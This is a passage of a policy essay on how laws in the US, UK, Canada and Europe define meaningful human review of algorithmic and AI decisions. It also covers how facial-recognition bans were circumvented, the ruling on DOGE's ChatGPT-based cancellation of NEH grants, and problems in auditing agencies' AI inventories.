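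A language model is harder to regulate than a risk score because it can also write the judge's reasons. A score leaves a number on a worksheet, and the judge's written reasons can show that she considered other things. Virginia requires written reasons when a judge departs from the sentencing guidelines, so a departure takes some effort and an appeal court has something to examine. If software writes the reasons, they no longer show that anyone thought about the case. Even the record called for in Hayes's original bill might not have helped, because the judge could have asked the same chatbot to explain why she accepted its recommendation.

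A stricter rule would apply the same order of work here, requiring the judge to write a short note of the sentence and her main reasons before using a language model. She could then use the model to find mistakes, such as a misread guideline, or to make the text clearer. The court could also keep the model's first draft and every later change, as Virginia's pending bill would require of the police, and disclose them to the defence on request. An appeal court could then compare the draft with the judge's note, and the defendant's lawyer would have something specific to challenge.

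## What counts as a human decision

Virginia requires a judge to make the sentencing decision but does not describe what making it involves, so a judge who adopts a chatbot's draft probably complies. Other texts do describe the human act, and they ask for different things:

- Formal authority means that the rules allow the person to change the outcome.
- Knowledge means that she understands the case and the ways the software can go wrong.
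- Time means that she has long enough to use that knowledge on each case.
- Willingness to disagree means that she rejects the software's output when she has reason to.

A caseworker may have full authority over 200 files but only one afternoon to clear them. Another may have a whole day for one file but a manager who makes her justify every departure from the system's score. A legislature can grant authority in one sentence, but the agency has to spend money to give caseworkers the knowledge and time to use it. No law can make caseworkers willing to depart from the score, although an agency can easily discourage them from doing so.

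### The decision-maker in Gillibrand's bill

Senator Gillibrand's military bill, S. 4656, would require the defence secretary to identify an "accountable human decision-maker" for each high-consequence use of AI. That person would need a documented account of what the commander intends, training on how the system can fail, and the information needed to understand its significant outputs. The person would also need the "authority and practical ability" to pause, override or shut down the system, and a procedure for escalating doubts and odd results for further review.

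The bill allows an accountable "chain of decision-makers" instead of one person. In a chain, a technician might have the training, an analyst might have the evidence and a general might have the power to stop the system. The department could argue that the chain meets all the requirements, even though no one person in it does. The duty to provide information also applies only "to the extent technically feasible", so the bill requires less when a model's output is harder to explain.

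The list does not mention time. An officer who approves a thousand targets a day, at about 86 seconds each, could have the training, access to the evidence, an off switch and a superior to call. The words "practical ability" concern pausing, overriding or ending the use of the application, so she could have that ability and still lack the time to judge each target properly.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

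Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A signature alone could arguably exempt a decision from the rules under the plain words of Article 22, but it therefore no longer does. The provisions took effect on February 5, 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

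The Act does not define "meaningful" but directs people to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can also make regulations, which Parliament must approve, declaring that a type of case does or does not involve meaningful human involvement. A government could use that power to declare whether a one-minute review is enough.

The definition has two main consequences. If nobody was meaningfully involved, the person affected has a right to information about the decision, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. If the decision also uses sensitive data, such as health records, the Act prohibits it unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets conditions that include a substantial public interest. An office that decides disability benefits could therefore be breaking the law if its human review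 isn't meaningful.

The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had the authority to reject the result but never looked at it.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has filled in much of what the Act leaves open. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

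- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks; and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should apply these criteria to every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of how she was involved. Spot checks are not enough, though New York's 2024 definition of meaningful human review arguably allowed them. The review must also come before the decision takes effect. A later review, at the request of the person affected, does not turn a machine's decision into a human one. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this kind of review "human intervention".

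The official in the earlier example read a risk score of 82 for a minute and refused housing aid. She had the authority, but she ignored the data behind the score, so her decision was solely automated under the draft guidance.

The ICO applies a lower standard in one of its own examples. An automated clock flags an employee as repeatedly late, a manager reviews the clock's data and issues a warning, and the ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock is wrong, the manager is reading the same wrong data. The Dutch regulator's 2025 guidance is better on this point. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. Under that rule, the manager would probably have to ask the employee why she was late.

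The draft guidance also seems inconsistent about fixed rules. The ICO does not count designing a system as meaningful involvement, because the design comes long before any decision about a particular person. Yet if a business decides which payment cards to accept and a program applies that rule, the ICO considers that a human made the decision. The final guidance should use a benefits example to make clear that working out what someone owes counts as a decision, because it requires an analysis of their personal information, which the ICO treats as the mark of one. Otherwise, an agency could argue that Robodebt worked like the payment card rule, since officials chose the averaging rule and the software only applied it.

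In its July 2026 list of planned guidance, the ICO expected to publish the final version in winter 2026. Its mid-November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still describes the guidance as forthcoming. Mistakes about human involvement can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

### Canada's four levels

In Canada, the human role varies with how much harm a decision can do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, sorts federal decisions into four levels, from little or no impact to effects that are often irreversible. Software may make decisions at the lower two levels without direct human involvement. At the upper two, the process must include "specific human intervention points" and a human must make the final decision.

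The training rules also depend on the level. At level II, the department needs only to document the system. At level III, employees must complete courses. At level IV, they must take the courses on a recurring basis, and the department must be able to verify that they did. The directive does not describe how the person should reach the final decision. If the housing decision were federal, the official who glanced at the 82 would satisfy the final-decision rule, as long as she had taken the courses and the process had the required intervention points.

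The directive's other duties, such as impact assessment, bias testing and explaining refusals, still apply when an official signs the decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that assist an officer who makes the final decision. In Britain, by contrast, the special rules on automated decisions stop applying to an agency once its human involvement is meaningful, although LOTI notes that other duties of review and transparency often remain. Canada's approach gives an agency less reason to add a person just for show. The federal government proposed changes to the directive in November 2024 (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024), so the current wording may differ.

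### A checklist that mentions time

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, covers all four elements in its non-binding *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks after demanding decisions. It also suggests that reviewers should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and that two people should independently check decisions with legal effects.

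The workload limit is the most useful idea for a legislature because outsiders can check the number. If a law required officials to spend 20 minutes on each refusal, an agency that issued 10,000 refusals a year would need about 3,300 hours of their time, or roughly two full-time officials, so an agency with one half-time official could not have complied.

| Text | Authority | Knowledge | Time | Willingness to disagree |
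|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4656 (bill) | Required, including a practical ability to stop the system | Training; basis of outputs where feasible | Not mentioned | Only a procedure for passing on doubts |
| UK Act | Implied by "meaningful" | Implied by "meaningful" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UK Act, intelligence services | An "opportunity" to reject | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
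| ICO draft guidance | Required | Training; data behind the decision | Review before the decision takes effect, but no minimum | Only that involvement is not a "token gesture" |
| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | A human makes the final decision | Documentation and training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EDPS checklist (not binding) | Recommended | Recommended | Workload limit | Protection from reprisal; exercises with planted anomalies |

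### What reviewers do with their authority

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan compared rules like these with the evidence on how people behave. He examined 41 documents, of which 23 were laws or bills, eight gave policy guidance and ten concerned controversial risk assessment tools in the United States. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 relied on human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggested that it requires authority to disagree, an understanding of the system and attention to all the relevant information.

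Green found that the authority to reject a risk assessment often did not help. Judges in several American jurisdictions had this authority and frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Willingness to disagree therefore helps only if people disagree in the right cases.

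In the experiments Green reviewed, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people make better use of its predictions, and sometimes led them to trust wrong predictions more. Showing people how a model worked made them worse at finding and correcting its errors. This is a problem for Gillibrand's bill and the ICO's guidance, which both rely on the reviewer understanding the system.

Automation bias leads people to fail to act because the system gave no alert, or to follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Training reduces the bias but does not remove it, and it persists even when people are explicitly told to check the system. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, although nobody required them to follow the software.

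A score can also change how people think about a case even if they don't follow it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after they saw a risk assessment. A judge might believe she had weighed everything independently when the assessment had already led her to give risk more weight.

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, did override many of its errors. Many of the other findings on human review come from laboratory tasks, some with laypeople, and Green's review predates today's chatbots. A chatbot's fluent argument for its recommendation may be harder to resist than a number, though a reviewer can ask the chatbot questions.

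Organisations' reports of their own reviews are much more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of businesses that use AI, in which 84 percent said they check its outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking and only 2 percent reported no oversight. But the ICO also spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. According to Chambers, a legal directory, the employers did not realise this. The two findings cover different groups, and both can be true because someone can check a list of rejected candidates without considering any of them.

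### Poland and Catalonia

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could apply for. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the program scored each answer from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights. A question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. The program put 2 percent of people in the first group, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute.

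HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's group, so a low number of changes would be weak evidence that staff agreed with the program. The interview also gives a misleading impression of human involvement, because the person present throughout the procedure was there mainly to enter data, which the ICO's draft guidance would not count as involvement in the decision. The Polish digital-rights group Fundacja Panoptykon studied statistics from 100 labour offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and recommended a right to appeal against the result.

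About 750 people in Catalonia use RisCanvi, a risk assessment protocol, every day to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Justice professionals make the final decision and may disagree with the algorithm, but their evaluation apparently matches its result in the great majority of cases.

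Eticas Foundation, which investigates the social effects of algorithms, takes the agreement between staff and RisCanvi as a sign that staff accept the tool's result by default. But the tool and human experts should also usually agree if both are competent. Research by computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza's group found RisCanvi about as accurate as human experts and somewhat more lenient than prison officials.

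The agreement rate cannot settle this. A better test would give people cases whose outcome the researchers already know, and compare their predictions with and without the tool. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, asking people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime. There is less public evidence from RisCanvi's actual use. Eticas reports that the Catalan authorities have released only one detailed study of reoffending, based on 410 prisoners who received temporary release in 2010.

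### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

An official's override rate does not by itself show how carefully she reviewed a program's decisions. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applications and 30 of the refusals are wrong. One official reads every file and reverses exactly those 30. Another feels that she ought to reverse a few, and picks 30 at random. Both have an override rate of 3 percent, but the first has corrected every error, while the second has probably corrected one and approved 29 people who did not qualify, leaving 58 errors. If only two refusals had been wrong, a perfect reviewer would have an override rate of 0.2 percent and would look as if she had approved the program's decisions without checking them.

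A high rejection rate doesn't prove that officials decide independently either. Virginia's judges rejected most recommendations for an alternative to prison, but the recommendations still changed some sentences.

The rate at which officials override an AI system's recommendations is informative only if auditors also know how many of the recommendations were wrong. Auditors can estimate that number by re-deciding a sample of files or by planting known errors. They can also check how long each review took and whether the official opened the file, which would catch an official who chose at random.

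In 2019 the UK Information Commissioner's Office suggested that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, according to the law blog Data Protection Report (2019). The second condition makes this a sensible rule, because if routine agreement were enough, an agency could comply by setting officials a quota of overrides, and they would overturn some correct decisions to meet it.

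### Whether review clauses legitimise bad systems

Green argues that review clauses can be harmful as well as ineffective. When an agency wants to use a tool that critics consider inaccurate or unfair, the law allows it if a person oversees the result. The oversight requirement reassures legislators and the public, so the agency faces less pressure to fix the tool or give it up. The reviewers then miss many of the tool's errors, and the agency can blame them when it harms someone.

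Green criticizes the reasoning in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS risk scores. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and in that case it has to be good enough to do so. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

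Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, but the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the person who chose to give detectives that system bears more responsibility than the detective.

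The EU's AI Act requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But according to a Council of Europe text, if the law considers this requirement disproportionate, it need not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses, where a wrong match can cause someone to lose their liberty.

Green's argument works only if the agency would not adopt the tool without the review clause. Governments sometimes adopt bad systems without human review, as Michigan did with MiDAS and Australia did when it removed officers' checks from debt recovery. Where an agency would go ahead anyway, an imperfect reviewer is probably better than none. The argument is strongest where the tool is controversial and lawmakers want a compromise, as in most debates on function bans. It applies closely to a law like Virginia's,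 which reserves the decision for a judge and leaves the risk score in place.

### Better review

Some people respond to this evidence by asking for stricter bans. *El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish article that discusses RisCanvi and VioGén, a police tool that assesses the risk of gender violence, finds the AI Act's oversight duty ineffective in practice and calls for a "reserve of humanity" in public decisions. Italy's law on judges already has something similar, but it still lets AI support their work, so it still matters how well judges resist its suggestions.

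Others would improve the review. Green accepts that better design may help, but says it is an open question how much. His main concern is that an agency buys software because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. This is convincing for a risk score, because nobody can tell from a file that the chance of reoffending is 30 percent and not 40.

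That argument is much less convincing for errors of fact. An ordinary caseworker with the file and a telephone could have caught the Arkansas algorithm's mistake about the amputee, or Robodebt's averaged incomes, without understanding the software. A law should therefore require the reviewer to confirm the facts that matter most to the outcome, preferably with the applicant. This is more useful than training her in how the algorithm works.

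Reviewers can also make a preliminary decision before they see the software's output. Green calls this method promising and cites two studies in which it improved how people worked with an algorithm. A reviewer who has already formed her own view has to be persuaded to change it. The method also leaves a record of both decisions, which shows the agency how often the software changed her mind and whether it moved her towards refusal. An agency that bought the software to save her time will have little reason to use it this way unless a law requires it.

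Green would require an agency, before using a tool, to justify in writing why software belongs in that decision at all and to provide evidence that officials can oversee it. Developers would test the tool first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the result, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green would leave the decision entirely to people. This amounts to a function ban, but the agency could avoid it by improving the tool.

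The proposal would slow agencies down, and an agency that runs its own tests has a reason to make them easy. But agencies would have to measure how well their reviewers and software work together instead of assuming that they do. None of the 41 policies in Green's survey required an agency to test the two together before using them on the public.

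## Who is bound and who can enforce

Rules on human review bind only the bodies that the law names. If a law stops an agency from running a program, the agency may still be able to ask a neighbouring agency, a contractor or a volunteer to run it and send back the result. This is best documented in American cities that restrict police use of facial recognition. Most of those rules ban a technology rather than require human review, but a benefits office could likewise have another body score its files.

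### Searches by neighbouring forces

San Francisco has banned facial recognition in city departments since 2019. Under the city's Administrative Code, a department may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology on "City-issued" software or devices, or information obtained from it. The police have asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban began, according to The Washington Post, which reviewed police documents. Police in neighbouring Daly City ran some and a regional intelligence centre ran others, but none succeeded, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it for them*.

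Whether these searches broke the ordinance depends on what "City-issued" describes. If it describes the recognition software, the ban does not cover a search on Daly City's system. If it describes the device on which the officer receives the result, an officer who opens the result on a city computer breaks the law. The second reading is better because the same section lets a department receive facial recognition results by accident, provided it did not "request or solicit" them and logs them in its annual report. That exception would have little purpose if the ban never covered results from outside systems.

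On the better reading, the officers broke the ordinance as soon as they received an answer, since even "no match" is information. But sending the photo was not itself a breach, because the ordinance's four forbidden acts do not include "request".

The wording that a Berkeley council committee recommended in September 2019 adds "request" to the list of barred acts, so an officer breaches the ban by sending another police force a photo for a facial recognition search, whatever that force does with it (City of Berkeley, 2019). Police may still use evidence they did not intentionally solicit. When the FBI published photos of the Capitol rioters and asked for help, Miami police had two detectives scan the faces, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021). A Berkeley officer could likewise publish a photo, ask the public for information and receive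 a match without having asked anyone for a search.

Austin's rule is broader than San Francisco's but weaker in law. Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) declares it "the stated policy of the City" not to use facial recognition, or information obtained from it, in criminal investigations. It has no "City-issued" limit, so it clearly covers results from a neighbouring force. Austin's police recorded 13 requests to a neighbouring department, according to Biometric Update. An officer who used a result broke the policy unless an exception applied for inadvertent receipt or imminent danger, which requires the City Manager's approval and a prompt public report. The resolution sets no penalty for ignoring it.

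### A private camera network in New Orleans

New Orleans' 2022 ordinance let police use facial recognition to search for a face in a still image after an incident, through the state's fusion centre (an office that shares intelligence between agencies). It also required reports to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*. For about two years, officers also received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. Its network includes more than 200 facial recognition cameras, and an app told officers when one of them found a possible match, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition camera network* (2025).

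The alerts broke the ordinance both by being live and by bypassing the state centre. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana, a civil-liberties group, makes the same two points in Michigan Public (2025). Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, calls the practice a "clear violation".

The police paused the alerts in April 2025, but some officers kept asking for searches. According to *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley 2026), officers were still sending Lagarde photos of people they wanted to find as late as November 2025. Stanley relies on emails that a privacy researcher, Matthew Wollenweber, obtained through public-records requests, and has no proof that the practice continued after that. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaint against the officers on the ground that sending a photo was not a "use" of facial recognition.

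Under that argument, a ban on use would cover only operating the software. This fits badly with an ordinance that requires officers to run searches through the state centre, since the requirement would be pointless if they could ask anyone else instead. A drafter can still avoid the dispute by copying Berkeley and forbidding requests.

### Clauses that reach outsiders

Laws that cover outside help usually bind anyone who acts on the agency's behalf, as New York's LOADinG Act did before its repeal. This works for a company hired to score applications, but less well for Project NOLA, which has no contract with the police. Lagarde could say that he acts for himself and merely shares what he finds.

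San Francisco's code covers informal partners better. A department needs the Board of Supervisors' approval for any "oral or written agreement" under which an outsider regularly provides data from surveillance technology. This probably includes an informal understanding between the police and a camera owner. In 2024 voters let the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval, but the separate ban on facial recognition still applies.

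A city can also regulate outside groups directly. Portland, Oregon, passed one ordinance for its own bureaus and another that bans private entities from using facial recognition in places of public accommodation, such as hotels. The second would cover a Project NOLA camera in a hotel but probably not one on a house. Austin's resolution forbids private corporations to use the technology on city property. A similar rule in New Orleans might have stopped some of Project NOLA's cameras, because the police let it install them on city property.

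The Austin City Council's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026) would add control through contracts. The version on the council's February agenda calls for an ordinance that would require council approval of agreements with outside bodies and put the city's rules into vendors' contracts. It bars only facial recognition "inconsistent with City policy", so what is forbidden would still depend on the 2020 resolution and its emergency exception. City Cast Austin's report that the act does not allow facial recognition tools is therefore broader than the draft's wording.

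Exemptions can also remove public bodies from a ban. San Francisco's ban does not apply to federally regulated facilities at its airport and port. Under the code, the chapter may not "obstruct" the legal powers of the District Attorney or the Sheriff, so a prosecutor could argue that a search was part of an investigation the city cannot restrict.

The safest wording for a ban on using AI to refuse benefits would bar the agency from relying on a machine's output, whoever produced it. The agency then could not avoid the ban by moving the software to another office. The law would also need to bind contractors that make the decision themselves, as the companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot do in practice.

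### Remedies

A ban has little force unless somebody who knows of a breach can act on it.

| Remedy | Example | Who can use it | How they might learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Austin's 2020 policy; section 1638 on nuclear weapons | Council members or members of Congress, who can question officials | Official reports or the press |
| Spending limit | The 2023 nuclear launch bill | Congress and its auditors; a taxpayer generally has no standing to sue | Spending records, if the agency paid for the software |
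| Invalid decision | The humanities grants ruling, below | The person who lost money or a benefit | The person knows the result but usually not how the agency reached it |
| Private lawsuit | San Francisco's ordinance | A "person affected", after giving the city time to correct the breach | The department's log, the press or a records request |
| Exclusion of evidence | Neither San Francisco's enforcement section nor Austin's resolution provides it | A defendant in a criminal case | Disclosure by the prosecutor |
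| Inspector's report | New Orleans' police monitor | The inspector, who needs no personal injury | The agency's files, but not necessarily a private partner's |

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) lets someone affected by a violation sue, but only after giving the city written notice and only if the department has not corrected the violation within 30 days. The court can then order the city to comply, but the ordinance does not mention damages. This process suits a continuing practice, such as a live camera feed, better than a single search, after which the department could delete the result, remind the officer of the rule and call the violation corrected. The department would have to post a notice of the correction, which might be how the public first learns of the search.

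The person with the best claim may never know they have one. If an officer sent a man's photo to Daly City and the search found nothing, he would have no reason to suspect it had happened. He could sue only if the department's log identified his case or a reporter told him. A ban could let a resident or a civil-liberties group sue without proving personal harm, at least in state courts, many of which are less strict about standing than federal courts. Cities would object to the cost of more lawsuits, though the 30-day correction period already limits that cost.

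Spending limits work better on weapons, which cost money, than on favours. A neighbouring police force can run a photo through facial recognition without payment, and Project NOLA had no contract for an auditor to examine.

Excluding evidence would give defendants a reason to look for breaches. Project NOLA played a role in dozens of arrests, according to Stanley, but nobody told the people arrested that facial recognition was involved. American courts generally exclude evidence for constitutional violations, not breaches of city ordinances, so a legislature would have to create an exclusion rule, probably at state level. The rule would also have to cover evidence that follows from a match. Otherwise police could use the match to find a suspect, have a witness pick him out and present only the witness in court.

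Excluding the evidence would let some guilty people go free because of how police found them, and it would not help someone whom police stop by mistake and release. Legislators would also need to decide how to treat older cases. Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, but cases that involve its past use are still in the courts (Blake, 2026, *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present in Milwaukee's criminal justice system*).

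Inspectors do not need standing, because they can investigate without having been harmed. In New Orleans, an internal audit preceded the April 2025 pause, and the city's independent police monitor reportedly raised concerns, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA's facial recognition push raises legal and civil rights questions*. But the audit followed complaints and press coverage. Officers also called and texted Project NOLA, sometimes from personal phones, and Stanley notes that open-records laws do not cover the organisation. An inspector limited to the department's files could easily miss most of these exchanges.

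### The humanities grants ruling

Where no law bans AI from a decision, people can still challenge the decision under general law. The leading recent example is a challenge over grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of these grants, worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, chose which grants to cancel.

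NEH staff had already rated grants from the Biden years for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, pasted the short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked "N/A" into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" without defining DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. Fox put the answers into the final lists. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

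By law, the NEH's chair awards grants after advice from a council of experts. The acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had been used. He asked DOGE staff to spare grants whose listed rationale showed no link to DEI, but told them it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE staff then sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

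On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the scholars and associations that had sued. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints, violated equal protection, and exceeded DOGE's powers because no statute let it end NEH grants. She declared the cancellations without legal effect and barred the government from enforcing them. The government appealed in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

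The government had tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers. The judge replied that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers (Ascher 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). She called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", according to International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. An agency therefore remains responsible when it adopts an AI tool's answers.

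None of this makes it illegal to use AI to cancel a grant. McMahon considered it irrelevant whether ChatGPT had labelled a grant correctly, because the test itself was unconstitutional. If Fox had read every description himself and applied the same test, he would still have violated the Constitution. If McDonald had freely adopted the list, the argument that DOGE exceeded its powers would have been much weaker. But the ruling shows the value of naming the official who must decide, as Virginia's law on sentencing does. McDonald's name on the letters did not make the cancellations valid, because emails and testimony showed that he had not made the decision.

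### Review for arbitrary decisions

The plaintiffs also argued that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", which the Administrative Procedure Act forbids. To pass this test, an agency must examine the relevant facts and adequately explain its decision. This claim is the most likely to help in an ordinary case where an agency relied on bad software and nobody targeted a viewpoint or usurped an official's powers.

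McMahon did not decide this claim, so the ruling leaves open how the test applies to AI. The plaintiffs had already won on other grounds, and Supreme Court orders in 2025 had cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts can hear such claims about terminated grants. The government wanted the dispute in the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money but generally cannot order an agency to change its conduct.

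The Regulatory Review explains why the test may be hard to apply. An agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignores an important part of the problem. Officials who follow a model's recommendation may not know which factors it weighed, and a vendor's licence can keep the model's training data secret. This is a strong objection to relying on a bare score or a one-line answer from ChatGPT, but a weaker one when the output includes reasons that an official can check against the file, although those may not be the reasons behind the answer.

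Better software may make this kind of review less effective. A court mostly examines the agency's explanation and the record behind it, and a current language model can write a much more convincing explanation than the "#DEI" that ended ChatGPT's note on the plastics project. An agency that loses can also often make the same decision again with better reasons. Under a function ban, the agency would need a person to make the decision, however good the machine's reasons were.

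The grantees could sue because they had lost money, and some had taken leave from their jobs to do the funded work, but even they had trouble finding out what had happened. The government first produced only 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025 the court ordered it to complete the record, and it produced about 3,700 more, which were the first to describe the use of ChatGPT. Someone who has lost a few hundred dollars in benefits is unlikely to obtain such records alone.

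A group lawsuit spreads the cost of suing. McMahon allowed one on behalf of about 1,400 grantees because the government had put them all through the same process, so a single answer could settle every case. Automated decisions often share a process in this way. If an official briefly reviews each file, however, the agency can argue that every decision was separate. A token review could therefore both satisfy a weak ban and make a group lawsuit harder.

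A legislature could make a function ban easier to enforce by making any refusal that breaches it invalid and by requiring refusal letters to name the official who decided and any software that contributed. Applicants would then have a reason to challenge a refusal and some evidence to start with. Agencies would fear that one flaw in a shared process could invalidate thousands of refusals at once. The law could limit that risk by giving the agency a fixed period to decide the cases again, during which the agency would keep paying people who were already receiving the benefit.

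## Auditing civil agencies

A rule that makes unlawful refusals invalid helps applicants only if somebody can identify those refusals. Identifying them is harder under a ban on machine decisions than under most rules, because the auditor has to show that something did not happen. She can check whether an agency bought a program by looking for the invoice, but to confirm that no program decided any of last month's refusals, she would have to rule it out for each one.

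Sampling can't rule out machine decisions. If an auditor picks 300 of a month's 12,000 refusals at random and finds no sign of a machine decision, she can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below about 1 percent, or 120 refusals a month. This estimate also assumes that machine decisions leave signs, but a caseworker who copied a program's answer could leave the same file as one who reached that answer alone.

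It is easier to show that a person did decide. Someone who decides a case opens documents, spends time on them, sometimes phones the applicant and occasionally catches a mistake, and an auditor can look for evidence of this. The Dutch court in the Uber case took this approach when it expected Uber to prove that its reviewers had really intervened.

This section uses a hypothetical benefits agency to compare audit methods. The law lets the agency's software recommend refusals but requires meaningful human review of each one. The software recommends 12,000 refusals a month, and ten reviewers go through them and change 60. An auditor could check the agency in six ways, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

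### Public inventories

A public inventory lists the automated systems that an agency uses. The US government's 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. If the benefits agency listed its program as one that recommends refusals, an applicant's lawyer would know what records to ask for. An inventory can also reveal a system before it is in use. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) highlighted a Bureau of Prisons plan for software that would assess new inmates' "potential for misconduct".

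A missing entry is much weaker evidence, because agencies write their own lists. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the department initially left 66 uses out of its inventory, including the facial recognition system of its immigration enforcement agency, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Agents began using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with official records, in May 2025. The news site 404 Media reported on the app before it appeared in the inventory, according to FedScoop.

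Other agencies have similar gaps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS's inventory omitted some of its uses of AI. When GAO checked 20 agencies' earlier inventories, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15, and two agencies had listed systems they later decided were not AI. FedScoop notes that the federal list also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so it can't be used to check a ban on military uses.

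New York State had no list when its Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited four state agencies in 2025. The motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition software from the state's AI policy, although the state's technology office had determined that the policy covered it, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. DiNapoli complained that the policy "leaves agencies free to determine what is, or is not, responsible use of AI", as quoted in Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025).

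New York City has had longer to fix the problem. DiNapoli's office first audited its handling of AI in 2023, and Smart Cities Dive reports that by the August 2026 follow-up the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but a longer list can still be incomplete. The city also had to create an office by June 2026 to evaluate these tools and handle public complaints. By August it had budgeted for six posts and announced little else.

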